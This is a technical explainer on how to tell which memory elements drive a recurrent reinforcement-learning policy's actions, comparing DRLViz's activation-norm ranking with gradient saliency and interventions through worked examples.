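# Explaining what drives a recurrent policy's choices: action-probability gradients and activation norms

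## The policy, its memory and the question to be answered

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The agent's policy is the rule that maps its current observation to an action, and is now usually a neural network. A recurrent policy is a neural network with a memory, called the hidden state. This is a vector of numbers that the network updates at every step and uses to pick an action.

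Someone who wants to know why a trained agent turned left may have a hundred or so unlabeled memory elements (the single coordinates of the agent's hidden state), each with a value between -1 and 1, and no indication of which ones mattered. Two simple scores can rank these elements. The activation norm uses the size of their values, and gradient saliency uses how strongly the action probabilities respond to a small change in each. *DRLViz* (Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf, 2019) presents a visual tool for browsing an agent's memory. The paper describes both scores and bases the tool on the activation norm. The paper's agent is small enough to describe from camera to action.

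### Why the agent needs a memory

An agent that walks through a maze with a forward-facing camera sees only what is in front of it. Two corridors can look the same, and objects it has passed are out of view. Such problems are called partially observable, unlike chess, where a program sees the whole board. The simplest example is the T-Maze, in which the agent sees a cue at the start, walks down a corridor and must turn left or right at the end according to the cue. The cue is no longer visible at the junction, so a policy that reads only the current observation can do no better than guess. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026) starts from this task and introduces the Endless T-Maze, which chains such corridors together and gives a new cue that replaces the last. The policy must remember each cue until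 it has made the turn, then discard it when the next one appears.

The belief vector gives the probability of each possible state of the world, given an agent's history of observations and actions. It contains everything an optimal decision needs, as Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) recall in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, so the agent doesn't have to keep the full history. A recurrent policy instead learns some compressed summary of the history, and whether that summary resembles a belief vector is an open question. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) treats belief-tracking as the standard interpretation and develops another alongside it, in which the hidden state acts as the co-state, a quantity from control theory that tracks how future cost would change with the state. An analyst therefore can't assume what a memory element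 represents.

### One step of the DRLViz agent

The agent plays a task in ViZDoom, a research simulator made from the 1990s video game Doom. Beeching, Wolf and colleagues (2019) designed the task in *Deep Reinforcement Learning on a Budget* as a low-compute stand-in for the problems a household robot faces. The agent must find four items in a fixed order: a green armor, a red armor, a health pack and a blue sphere called a soul-sphere. Walls, items and starting position change from episode to episode. Each correct item adds 0.5 to the reward, a wrong one subtracts 0.25 and ends the episode, and every step subtracts 0.0001. The agent has a 90-degree view and no map.

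An episode lasts at most 525 steps. Beeching and colleagues cap theirs at 2,100 simulator steps, which would also give 525 decisions, since the agent acts once every four steps. Their baseline agent, which has the same general design, came close to the best possible policy with four items and failed with eight. A memory of this kind can therefore handle four items, so it should contain something for an analysis to find.

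One step runs as follows.

```
f_t = features(image_t)
h_t = GRU(h_(t-1), f_t)
l_t = W * h_t + b
p_t = softmax(l_t)
a_t = the action with the largest p_t
```

The image has 112 by 64 pixels in three colours. Three convolutional layers, which scan it for local patterns, reduce it to 32 grids of 10 by 4 numbers, and a further layer condenses those into the feature vector f_t. A gated recurrent unit, or GRU, combines the features with the previous memory h_(t-1) and produces the new memory h_t, a vector of 128 elements. A fully connected layer with weights W and biases b then turns the memory into five logits, one score for each available action: forward, left, right, forward-left and forward-right. The softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum:

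`p_t(a) = exp(l_t(a)) / sum over all actions b of exp(l_t(b))`

During training the agent sometimes takes a less probable action in order to explore. Once trained, it always takes the most probable one.

Everything that the agent carries from one step to the next passes through the GRU. Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*, give its update as

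`h_t = (1 - z_t) * h_(t-1) + z_t * candidate`

where the multiplication runs element by element. The candidate is a proposed new memory, which the unit computes from the current features and the old memory and squeezes through a tanh, so that each of its entries lies between -1 and 1. The update gate z_t holds one number between 0 and 1 for each memory element, and it sets how far that element moves from its old value towards the candidate. Take an element that stands at 0.9, with a candidate of -0.5. If the gate is at 0.1, the new value is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × (-0.5) = 0.76, and most of the old content survives. If the gate is at 0.9, the new value is -0.36. An element whose gate stays near 0 can keep its value for hundreds of steps. And because each new value is a weighted average of two numbers within the range -1 to 1, an element that starts at zero never leaves that range.

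Anyone who reads gate values from working code needs to know which convention it uses. In the *GRU* documentation for PyTorch, the library that Jaunet and colleagues used, z_t multiplies the old memory and 1 - z_t multiplies the candidate. A gate of 0.95 therefore means that an element keeps 95% of its old value in PyTorch, but only 5% in the equation above.

A GRU exposes its whole state to the rest of the network, as Chung and colleagues point out, whereas the LSTM, an older gated design, keeps a memory cell and exposes only a filtered copy of it. In the DRLViz agent, the action layer reads the same vector that the policy carries forward.

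The DRLViz agent updates its memory before choosing an action, so h_t already contains information from the current image. An element of h_t can therefore be important solely because of what is on the screen now, and one has to look at h_(t-1) to isolate what the agent remembers. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) writes the general case differently, with a policy that reads the current observation together with a memory formed before that observation.

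The weights come from advantage actor-critic training, or A2C. The network has a second output besides the policy, an estimate V of the discounted reward still to come. When an action leads to a return R, the training loss for that step is

`loss = -log p_t(a_t) * (R - V) + λ * (R - V)^2`

The first term makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the estimate and less likely if it turned out worse. The second term improves the estimate, and λ balances the two terms. Jaunet and colleagues ran 16 copies of the agent in parallel and updated the weights every 128 steps. This loss doesn't tie any memory element to a meaning. In Beeching and colleagues' formulation, the policy and the estimate also share parameters, so an element could mainly help compute the estimate and have little to do with the choice of action.

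### What it means for an element to drive a choice

Saying that an element of the memory drives a choice should mean that the action probabilities would have been different if that element had been different and the rest of the memory had stayed the same.

An invented example shows what the claim leaves open. Suppose that at some step the logits are 2.0 for forward, 1.0 for right and 0 for each of the other three actions, so the softmax gives forward a probability of 0.56 and right 0.21. One memory element has a value of 0.8 and feeds only into the forward logit, with a weight of 1.5, so it supplies 1.2 of the 2.0. Lowering the element to 0.6 reduces the probability of forward to 0.49, and the agent still goes forward. Setting it to 0 reduces forward to 0.28 and raises right to 0.34, so the agent turns right.

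The element changed the probabilities in both cases but changed the action only in the second. A claim that an element drove a choice is therefore complete only if it specifies what value the element would have had instead and whether the outcome is a probability or the action itself. If an agent always takes the most probable action, a large shift in probability can leave the action unchanged, and a tiny shift can change it when two actions are almost equally probable.

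An element's counterfactual influence on a choice is also easy to confuse with what the element encodes. In the DRLViz paper's user study, for example, one of the three expert participants found an element that kept one sign until the green armor came into view and the opposite sign for the rest of the episode. He first thought it recorded that the agent had seen the green armor. But in other episodes, the element was near zero when no armor was in view at the start, and it seemed to respond to the red armor as well. He settled on the interpretation that it registers both that the agent has seen some armor and that it has gathered the green one. Beeching and colleagues had noticed something similar in another task, where many elements switched on or off when the agent first saw the object that indicated what to collect.

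This analysis looks for correlations between an element and events in the game. The correlations it finds may well be real, but they don't show whether the policy uses the element. Jaunet and colleagues acknowledge this and present the experts' findings as hints for hypotheses to test outside the tool.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) tested separately whether a recurrent agent's memory contained information about its future moves and whether the agent used that information. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They first trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read the agent's memory, to predict features such as the direction in which the agent would next push a box off a given square. The probes did far better than identical ones that read the raw board, which is evidence that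 the memory encodes the agent's future moves but does not show that the agent uses this information. They then altered the memory to test its effect on behaviour, and the behaviour changed accordingly.

How much the policy uses a memory element at the present step can differ from how much that element matters to the episode. Suppose an element records that the agent has the red armor. In a dead end, where the only sensible action is to turn round, changing that element may make no difference. But if the soul-sphere comes into view two hundred steps later, before the agent has found the health pack, the same element may determine whether the agent walks into the sphere and ends the run. Conversely, changing an element may make the agent turn one step late, after which it corrects itself and collects everything as before. Li and colleagues found this kind of recovery in trained policies on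 mazes and video games, where the hidden state soon returned to the loop it had been following after the memory was disturbed. They also observe that saliency methods mostly explain single actions, and that explaining coherent strategies over many steps requires other methods.

The episode question is harder for an agent than the corresponding question is for a network that reads a fixed text. In a rollout, one run of the policy in its environment, every action affects what the agent sees next, so a changed memory leads to changed observations, which change the memory again. *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the data for such an analysis must therefore consist of coherent trajectories that the agent could experience, and that the existing tools for inspecting hidden states, which researchers built for language, are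 poorly suited to linking memory, environment and behaviour.

### The two scores and three interventions

Write h_(t,i) for memory element i at step t. Its activation norm is its distance from zero, and over a stretch of n steps the distances add up:

`activation norm of element i = |h_(1,i)| + |h_(2,i)| + ... + |h_(n,i)|`

Its gradient saliency is the size of the derivative of an action's probability with respect to that element, usually for the action that the agent took:

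`gradient saliency of element i at step t = |∂p_t(a_t) / ∂h_(t,i)|`

The norm can be computed from a recording of the hidden state alone, but the gradient also requires the network, or at least the layers between the hidden state and the action probabilities.

An intervention, unlike either calculation, changes something in the agent. The experimenter overwrites a memory element and records what the policy then does, either at that step or for the rest of the rollout. Zeroing sets the element to 0. Mean replacement sets it to its average over many recorded steps. Patching sets it to its value from another episode, such as one in which the agent had not yet seen any armor. Each method supplies the alternative value that the counterfactual claim needs, and the three can produce different results for the same element.

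The DRLViz tool displays an episode as a heat map with 128 rows, one for each memory element, and up to 525 columns. Users can sort the rows by activation norm, and Jaunet and colleagues described the top-ranked elements as those most involved in decisions. They named gradients of the action probabilities as the alternative and granted that these would show how a chosen action depends on the current memory, but they preferred norms because they wanted to follow actions through the whole episode. They also considered displaying both, but left that for later because they didn't yet know how to keep such a tool usable.

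## Ranking memory elements by the size of their activations

To rank elements by activation norm, an analyst runs the trained policy for an episode, saves the hidden state at every step and stacks the vectors side by side, so that each column is a step and each row is a memory element. Then the analyst scores and sorts the rows:

```
for t = 1 to n:
    run one step of the policy
    store h_t as column t of the table H
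for each element i:
    score_i = |H_(i,1)| + |H_(i,2)| + ... + |H_(i,n)|
sort the rows of H by score, largest first
```

Jaunet and colleagues recorded 20 episodes with different item and starting positions. At every step they also stored the camera image, the action probabilities and a list of the items in view. In the DRLViz heat map, negative values are blue, positive values are orange and values near zero are gray. The original order of the rows has no meaning, and sorting by norm puts the darkest rows at the top. A user can sort by the whole episode or a selected stretch of it. The tool keeps the order when the user opens another episode, so the user can easily check whether an element that stood out in one episode also stands out in another.

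### Four sorting criteria

DRLViz offers four criteria. For an episode of n steps, they are:

```
ACTIVATION_i = sum over t of |h_(t,i)|
CHANGE_i     = sum over t of |h_(t,i) - h_(t+1,i)|
STABLE_i     = 1 / CHANGE_i
SIMILAR_i    = |mean of h_(t,i) over the episode
                - mean of h_(t,i) over a chosen interval|
```

ACTIVATION is the activation norm. CHANGE adds up how much an element changes from one step to the next, and STABLE reverses the CHANGE ranking. SIMILAR requires the user to mark an interval, such as the steps in which the agent approached an item. Despite its name, it gives high scores to elements that behave differently in that interval. Jaunet and colleagues describe it as a comparison with the steps outside the interval, but their formula appears to use the average of the whole episode. The ranking is the same either way, because the interval takes up the same share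 of the episode for every element.

The criteria can give very different results. In an invented episode of 500 steps, the agent picks up an item after step 250, and the user marks the last 250 steps as the interval.

| Element | ACTIVATION | CHANGE | SIMILAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.8 | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| -0.8 before the pickup, 0.8 after it | 400 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 0 before the pickup, 0.8 after it | 200 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
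| Alternates between 0.1 and 0.2 | 75 | 49.9 | 0 |

ACTIVATION gives the same score to the constant element and the one that changes sign, although only the sign-changing element responds to the pickup. CHANGE ranks the jittery element far above the others because its hundreds of tiny changes add up to more than a single large change. SIMILAR ranks the sign-changing element first because it averages the values before taking the absolute value, but the user has to know in advance which stretch is interesting.

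The four formulas describe only the memory and contain no action, logit or output weight. Linking them to decisions therefore requires an assumption about what training does to a network.

### What users found with the criteria

The three experts in the user study came from two laboratories. Each saw a ten-minute demonstration and then explored recordings of the four-item agent. One had designed the agent and its task and had helped develop the tool.

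This expert marked the stretch between when the agent picked up the health pack and when it picked up the soul-sphere, and sorted by CHANGE. Two elements were blue during that stretch and gray for almost all of the rest of the episode. He called them flags, meaning elements that hold a yes-or-no fact, and suggested that they encoded that the agent had the health pack and should now look for the soul-sphere. But both elements had become active four steps before the agent reached the pack, so they might equally have encoded that the pack was close or that the agent had committed to fetching it.

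Another expert sorted by STABLE and found an element that became active when the agent first saw the health pack and stayed active until the agent had gathered both the red armor and the pack. He interpreted it as a flag for having seen the health pack. The third expert also used STABLE and found the element that changed sign when an armor came into view.

All three experts concluded that the agent works on one item at a time, and that its memory records what it has gathered but not the location of every item it has seen. This fits an episode in which the agent came across the soul-sphere before it had the red armor, and neither the memory nor a saliency map of the camera image showed a visible response. When the agent met the sphere again after it had collected the other three items, both showed one. These interpretations remain hypotheses because the experts only replayed recordings and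 never altered the memory.

The experts found these flags with CHANGE and STABLE. The activation norm was useful in another example, where an agent with 512 memory elements has to stay alive by collecting health packs and avoiding poison vials. Sorting the elements' rows by ACTIVATION showed that fewer than 50 were highly active throughout the episode. Most of the others were gray or were active for two to eight steps at a time. Some of the top rows were active only when a health pack was in view, which suggested that they represented health packs. For five steps, they stayed inactive although a pack was in view. The saliency map didn't highlight the pack either, so the agent may not have detected it.

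Ranking by activation norm put some interesting rows at the top, and an agent that kept only its 256 most active elements performed about as well as one with its full memory. But an element that is active whenever a pack is visible may only reflect the current image.

### The argument from regularization

Jaunet and colleagues justify using norms by arguing that weight decay, dropout and batch normalization, which are common in deep network training, make high activations unlikely in features the network doesn't use. These techniques work in different ways and don't support the argument equally.

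Weight decay gives the best reason to rank memory elements by the size of their activations. It shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each update. If a weight helps reduce the training loss, the gradient counteracts this shrinkage; otherwise, the weight fades towards zero. Once the weights and bias that produce an element's candidate value have faded to zero, the candidate is tanh(0) = 0, and the element drifts to zero as its gate lets the candidate in. However, an element that reduces the loss in any way can survive weight decay, so one that only helps estimate future reward can stay large without affecting which action the agent takes.

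Dropout sets random elements to zero during training, which mainly spreads information over several elements so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any one of them. Dropping an element that nothing downstream uses leaves the loss unchanged, so dropout does not push that element's activations toward zero.

Batch normalization rescales each feature to a fixed mean and spread across a batch of examples, then usually multiplies the result by a learned factor. This gives the features a common unit, which makes their sizes easier to compare. But it also gives unused features the same spread as used ones, unless something else, such as weight decay, shrinks the learned factor. On its own, batch normalization therefore weakens the argument for ranking features by the size of their activations.

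It is also unclear whether the agent's training involved any of the three techniques. Jaunet and colleagues don't mention them in describing the training, and neither do Beeching and colleagues for their similar baseline. Beeching and colleagues do describe the starting weights and a limited search over the learning rate, the discount factor, the number of steps between updates and the weight of an entropy term. The entropy term penalizes overconfident action distributions, so it constrains the agent's output, not the size of any memory element. The training code may still have included the techniques, and Beeching and colleagues released their code, so someone could check.

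Ranking memory elements by activation size assumes that unused elements have activations near zero. The network starts with random weights, so every element is active to some degree before it has learned anything. The argument for the ranking is therefore weak if nothing in the training pushes unused elements towards zero.

### The precedents for using norms

Jaunet and colleagues cite two works on images as precedents, and neither ranks features by activation size alone. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced class activation mapping, which shows the parts of an image that lead a classifier to a given label. The network's last convolutional layer contains many units, each of which produces a grid of activations over the image. The network averages each grid and computes a class's score as a weighted sum of the averages.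 The map for class c applies the same weights at each location:

`M_c(x, y) = sum over units k of w_(c,k) * f_k(x, y)`

Here f_k(x, y) is the activation of unit k at that location, and w_(c,k) is the weight that connects unit k to class c. For one photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part, while the map for "palace" highlighted the flat lower part. The two maps differed only in their weights, so a map of activation norms would have looked the same for both labels.

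The DRLViz agent's action layer has the same form, so the equivalent quantity for a memory element is easy to write down:

`contribution of element i to the logit of action a = W_(a,i) * h_(t,i)`

These contributions, summed over all the elements and added to the bias, equal the logit exactly. Class activation mapping is thus a precedent for multiplying activations by output weights. On a standard benchmark for locating objects, Zhou and colleagues reported an error of 43% for this method, against about 51% for maps made by backpropagating gradients to the image. They didn't include unweighted activations in that comparison.

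In *MUREL*, Cadene, Ben-younes and colleagues (2019) built a network that answers questions about photographs. It represents each region of a photograph as a vector of 2,048 features, then keeps only the largest value of each feature across all the regions. The researchers measured a region's contribution by counting how many of these largest values it supplied. A region that supplied 512 of the 2,048 would have a contribution of 25%.

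This is a count of wins, so the margins don't matter. It suits a network that discards the losing values, but the DRLViz agent's action layer adds up all 128 elements. Cadene and colleagues do compute one norm, to find the region most affected by its surroundings. Instead of using the activations themselves, they take the norm of the contextual part of the region's vector divided by the whole updated vector.

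*Learning Visual Question Answering by Bootstrapping Hard Attention* (Malinowski, Doersch and colleagues, 2018) is a better precedent. Its network computes the norm of the feature vector at each image location, passes on the locations with the largest norms and drops the others. It performed about as well as networks that weigh every location. The paper also cites an earlier finding that, in a network trained only to classify images, the largest norms for a picture of a cat and a dog lay over the animals' faces. So the size of an activation can match its relevance even when training does not specifically encourage this.

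In the network that Malinowski and colleagues built, however, training can strengthen the link between a feature's size and its usefulness. Only the selected features affect the answer, so the researchers expect training to enlarge useful features and shrink useless ones that are selected. The DRLViz agent does not select memory elements by size. The norm in Malinowski and colleagues' network also summarizes a whole vector at one location, whereas ACTIVATION measures a single coordinate over time.

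### How the norm can mislead

The softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Comparing action a with an alternative b therefore comes down to the logit margin, which is the logit of a minus the logit of b. At a single step, element i contributes

`(W_(a,i) - W_(b,i)) * h_(t,i)`

to that margin. The activation norm keeps the size of h_(t,i) and drops everything else in the expression, and the common errors follow from that.

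An element that stays at 0.95 for all 525 steps of an episode has a norm of about 499, close to the maximum. If its output weight is 2 for each of the five actions, it adds 1.9 to every logit. This leaves the action probabilities unchanged, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The element therefore ranks near the top but has no effect on the current choice, though it could still influence later choices by affecting how the memory changes. If its weights differed between actions, it would add a fixed preference to every choice, say for going forward, but it couldn't explain why the agent went forward at one step and turned at the next.

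Ranking by activation norm can also underrate an element that has a small value but a large weight. An element with an activation of 0.05 and a weight difference of 10 between two actions moves their margin by 0.5. An element with an activation of 0.9 and a weight difference of 0.2 moves it by 0.18. The second element ranks higher because its activation is 18 times larger, although its effect on the margin is less than half as large.

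Taking absolute values also loses the sign. The element that changed from negative to positive when the green armor appeared was about equally strong before and after, so its norm per step barely changed. If its weight for turning right exceeded its weight for turning left by 2, a change from -0.8 to 0.8 would shift the margin by 3.2 and multiply the odds of right over left by about 25. The agent with 512 elements had a pair whose information seemed to lie entirely in the sign. One was negative when the agent turned left and positive when it turned right, and the other did the reverse. Jaunet and colleagues kept signed values in the heat map because positive and negative values of one element may lead to different decisions. A user can therefore see a change of sign there, but sorting by ACTIVATION won't help to find it.

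Finally, a value near zero can carry information. Suppose a T-Maze agent has a memory element h that goes to 0.9 after a "left" cue and stays at 0 after a "right" cue, and that the margin of left over right is 4h - 2, where the -2 comes from the biases. The margin is 1.6 after the left cue and -2 after the right cue, so the agent turns correctly both times. In an episode with a right cue, the element has a norm of zero and ranks last, although it is the agent's only information about which way to turn. Recording episodes with both cues would raise its norm, which is a good reason not to rank elements from a single episode.

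One element in the health-pack agent may work this way. It was pale orange for most of an episode, turned blue when the agent picked up a poison vial, and then faded through gray back to orange. The user who found it, by sorting with SIMILAR, thought it tracked the agent's health, which the agent never observes directly. If so, gray stands for an intermediate level of health. The element was pale for most of the episode, so it would probably have ranked low under ACTIVATION.

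A theoretical example is more extreme. Zhao and colleagues show that, when the hidden state of the world changes deterministically, a linear memory can store the logarithm of the belief vector, up to a constant shared by all elements. If the constant is set so that the probabilities sum to one, a state with probability 0.97 has a value of -0.03, and a state with probability 0.01 has a value of -4.6. Ranking by norm would therefore put the states the agent has almost ruled out above the state it believes it is in.

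### The choice of units

Behind these errors lies the fact that the size of an activation has no fixed unit. Suppose one multiplies each memory element by its own nonzero factor, so that h' = Dh, where D is a diagonal matrix with the factors d_i on its diagonal. The action layer can undo the change exactly:

`l = W h + b = (W D^-1) h' + b`

If the weights that update the memory compensate in the same way, the new network chooses every action with the same probability as the old one. The scores change as follows:

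```
|h'_i| = |d_i| * |h_i|
∂p/∂h'_i = (1 / d_i) * ∂p/∂h_i
h'_i * ∂p/∂h'_i = h_i * ∂p/∂h_i
```

For example, an element with a value of 0.8 and a weight of 1.5 to the forward logit contributes 1.2. Multiplying the element by 10 and dividing its weight by 10 gives a value of 8 and a weight of 0.15, so it still contributes 1.2. Its norm is now ten times larger and its gradient ten times smaller. Only the product of value and gradient stays the same under such rescaling. Suitable scaling factors could therefore put any element that isn't always zero at the top of the norm ranking, and any element with a nonzero gradient at the top of the gradient ranking, without changing the agent's behaviour.

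Even in this simple case, the product of the gradient and the norm depends on where an element's zero is set. Adding a constant to the element and adjusting the biases to compensate leaves the behaviour and the gradient unchanged, but it changes the norm and therefore the product. An element's zero is a matter of convention, like its unit, so a value of zero doesn't necessarily mean that the element is idle.

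Linear recurrent memories allow far more freedom. According to Zhao and colleagues, reinforcement-learning practitioners use them widely, partly because they train much faster than nonlinear ones. The basic form is

`z_k = A z_(k-1) + φ(x_k)`

where z_k is the memory, A is a matrix and φ is a network that encodes the latest input x_k. Now let z' = Pz, where P is any invertible matrix, which means that each new element can be a mixture of all the old ones. The new memory follows

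`z'_k = (P A P^-1) z'_(k-1) + P φ(x_k)`

which is again a linear recurrent memory. If the action layer uses W P^-1 in place of W, the agent's behaviour doesn't change at all. The same substitution works when A depends on the input.

In this setting, any score for a single element, including the product, depends on which elements are used to describe the memory. Suppose two elements have values 0.5 and 0.3, and a logit margin is twice the first element, so their contributions are 1.0 and 0. Replace them with their sum, u = 0.8, and their difference, v = 0.2. The margin is u + v, which still equals 1.0, but the contributions are now 0.8 and 0.2. Likewise, one could mix the elements of the logarithmic belief memory so that none corresponds to any state of the world, and the agent would act exactly as before.

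A design that requires A to be diagonal removes some of this freedom. If the diagonal entries are all different, only reordering and rescaling the elements keep A diagonal, so the product is again well defined as long as the zero point is fixed.

A GRU allows far fewer ways to rescale or recombine its memory elements without changing the policy's choices. An element can't be made ten times larger, because tanh only produces candidates between -1 and 1. Flipping an element's sign works, because tanh(-x) = -tanh(x), and so does reordering the elements. Mixing two elements generally fails, because each has its own gate and its own tanh. Flipping signs and reordering don't change the size of any value or gradient, so each element's activation norm and gradient saliency are well defined within a given GRU.

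The restriction is weaker for small values because tanh is almost a straight line close to zero (tanh(0.1) is 0.0997 and tanh(0.2) is 0.197). If an element always stays between -0.1 and 0.1, making it about twice as large and halving its outgoing weights would barely change the agent's behavior. The bound also applies only to the memory, not the weights that read it, so an element that never exceeds 0.1 but has an output weight of 15 can add as much to a logit as an element at 1 with a weight of 1.5.

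## Computing the gradient of an action's probability at one step

Unlike the activation norm, the gradient accounts for the weights that connect the memory to the actions. In the DRLViz agent, a single layer of weights, called a linear readout, turns the memory into logits, so the gradient has a short exact formula.

### The softmax derivative

Let w_a be the row of output weights for action a, with one weight per memory element. The logit of a is then

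`l_a = w_a · h + bias_a`

where the dot multiplies matching entries and adds up the products. Taking the logarithm of the softmax gives

`log p_a = l_a - log(sum over actions b of exp(l_b))`

Now differentiate with respect to the memory. The first term gives w_a. The second is the logarithm of a sum, so its derivative is the derivative of the sum divided by the sum. Each action b contributes w_b times exp(l_b), and the division turns exp(l_b) into the probability p_b. Hence

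`∂log p_a / ∂h = w_a - sum over b of p_b w_b`

The derivative of log p_a is the derivative of p_a divided by p_a, so multiplying both sides by p_a gives

`∂p_a / ∂h = p_a * (w_a - sum over b of p_b w_b)`

The sum is the average of the actions' weight rows, weighted by each action's probability. An element therefore has a large gradient when its weight for action a is far above or below that average. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) writes out the same derivative for image classifiers.

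The earlier example with logits of 2.0, 1.0 and three zeros shows how well the formula predicts. The memory element feeds only the forward logit, with a weight of 1.5, so the gradient for forward is 0.56 × (1.5 - 0.56 × 1.5) = 0.37. If the element falls by 0.2, the gradient predicts that the probability of forward falls by 0.074, and it actually falls by 0.075. If the element falls by 0.8, to zero, the gradient predicts a probability of 0.27 for forward, and the true value is 0.28. The gradient for right is -0.18, which predicts that the same change raises right to 0.35, above forward, so the two gradients correctly predict that the agent turns right.

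### Fixed weights behind the gradient

The memory vector h does not appear on the right-hand side of the formula, so it affects the gradient only through the action probabilities. Two steps with the same action probabilities therefore have the same gradients, however much their memories differ.

With only two actions, a and b, the formula becomes

`∂p_a / ∂h = p_a * (1 - p_a) * (w_a - w_b)`

The weight difference does not change after training, and at each step p_a(1 - p_a) multiplies every element by the same number. Gradient saliency therefore ranks the elements identically at every step of every episode, and an analyst could get the ranking from the weights without running the agent.

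With more actions the ranking can shift, because the formula then mixes several weight differences:

`∂p_a / ∂h = p_a * sum over b of p_b * (w_a - w_b)`

Suppose forward has a probability of 0.6. One memory element's weight for forward is 2 higher than its weight for right and equal to its weight for left. A second element's weight for forward is 2 higher than its weight for left and equal to its weight for right. If right has a probability of 0.35 and left 0.05, the gradient is 0.42 for the first element and 0.06 for the second. If the probabilities of right and left are swapped, the two gradients swap too. The gradient is thus larger for elements that separate the chosen action from its most likely alternatives.

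*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves a result of the same form for Grad-CAM, a gradient-based version of class activation mapping. A map based on a class's probability equals a probability-weighted sum of differences between maps based on logits. Subtracting the maps removes image regions that support a competing class.

In the DRLViz agent, the gradients for any one action are mixtures of four fixed weight differences. The output weights and the action probabilities that Jaunet and colleagues recorded would be enough to compute every one-step gradient. This agent's one-step gradients therefore mostly reflect fixed output weights. They show how strongly each element could affect the choice, but not whether its current value does. Gradients with respect to earlier memories also pass through the GRU, so they depend on its contents more directly.

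### Output saturation

As the probability p_a of action a approaches 1, the average weight row approaches w_a, so the difference between them goes to zero, and so does the gradient of every element. With two actions, every element's gradient contains the factor p_a(1 - p_a), which is 0.25 when p_a is 0.5, 0.09 when it is 0.9, and about 0.001 when it is 0.999.

With two actions, saturation shrinks all gradients at a step by the same factor, so their ranking within the step is preserved, but comparisons between steps are distorted. An analyst who looks for the steps with the largest gradients will mostly find those where the agent was undecided, even if the memory was decisive in the confident choices.

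DRLViz displays the ambiguity of each decision, defined as 1 minus the variance of the action probabilities, which could reveal the problem. In one comparison, Jaunet and colleagues found high ambiguity when the agent faced dead ends, while more memory elements were active when it faced health packs. Gradients would probably be larger at the dead ends, so gradients and activation norms could give different results for when the memory matters.

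How certain a policy becomes depends partly on its training. In *Resolving State-Representation Mismatch*, Xiao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a planner that receives the starting image of a grid puzzle once, then chooses all its moves using a GRU memory. They measured the entropy of the planner's action distribution, which is zero when the planner is certain of its move and higher when the probability is more spread out. On mazes, the average entropy was 0.0045 when the training targets contained only optimal moves, and 0.4833 when the researchers spread 30% of the target weight over all safe moves.

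A two-action policy with those entropies, in natural-log units, would give its preferred action a probability of about 0.9995 in the first case and 0.81 in the second. The factor p_a(1 - p_a) would be nearly 300 times as large in the second case. The planners nevertheless found a shortest solution in 91.8% and 96.3% of the mazes respectively, so gradient size can differ greatly between two agents that perform about equally well. The entropy term that Beeching and colleagues used in training should likewise keep gradients from becoming very small.

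### A four-element example

Suppose an agent can only go forward or turn, and its memory h has four elements. Subtracting each element's weight for turning from its weight for forward gives the margin weights v = (0, 3, 4, 1), and the biases are zero. The logit margin is then m = v · h, and the probability of going forward is 1 / (1 + exp(-m)). In state A, the margin is 1.6 and the probability of going forward is 0.832.

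| Element | Value | Margin weight | Gradient of probability | Value × margin weight | Probability after zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.832 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 3 | 0.419 | 1.8 | 0.450 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 4 | 0.559 | 0.2 | 0.802 |
| 4 | -0.40 | 1 | 0.140 | -0.4 | 0.881 |

The activation norm ranks element 1 highest, although that element has no influence on the choice. The gradient ranks element 3 highest, which is correct for small changes of equal size. Adding 0.1 to element 3 raises the probability to 0.881, while adding 0.1 to element 2 raises it only to 0.870. But element 3 is already almost zero, so zeroing it changes little. Zeroing ranks element 2 highest, and element 2 is the only one whose removal makes the agent turn.

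Element 4 shows why the signs of both the gradient and the value matter. Its gradient is positive, so a higher value would make the agent more likely to go forward. But its current value is negative, which makes turning more likely. Setting it to zero therefore makes the agent more likely to go forward.

In state B, elements 2 and 3 are both strongly active. The margin is 6.0 and the probability of going forward is 0.9975.

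| Element | Value | Gradient of probability | Value × margin weight | Probability after zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0.9975 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.0074 | 3.0 | 0.953 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.0099 | 3.4 | 0.931 |
| 4 | -0.40 | 0.0025 | -0.4 | 0.998 |

Every nonzero gradient is about 57 times smaller than in state A, although elements 2 and 3 now support going forward more strongly. Zeroing either one also has little effect, because the other still keeps the margin well above zero. Zeroing both reduces the probability to 0.401, and the agent turns. Because either element alone can keep the agent going forward, a test that changes one element at a time could wrongly suggest that neither matters.

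### Choosing what to differentiate

An analyst can differentiate the action's probability, the logarithm of that probability, the action's logit, or the logit margin over a named alternative. To compare these four targets, let the weights for forward be (2, 3, 4, 1) and those for turning be (2, 0, 0, 0), which gives the same margin weights as before.

| Target | Gradient | Element 1, both states | Element 3, state A | Element 3, state B |
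|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | p_a (w_a - average row) | 0 | 0.559 | 0.0099 |
| Log-probability | w_a - average row | 0 | 0.672 | 0.0099 |
| Logit | w_a | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Logit margin | w_a - w_b | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Like the probability, the log-probability saturates when the action is nearly certain, but its gradient can remain large when the action is very unlikely. In state B, the gradient of the probability of turning is -0.0099 for element 3, while the gradient of the log-probability is -3.99.

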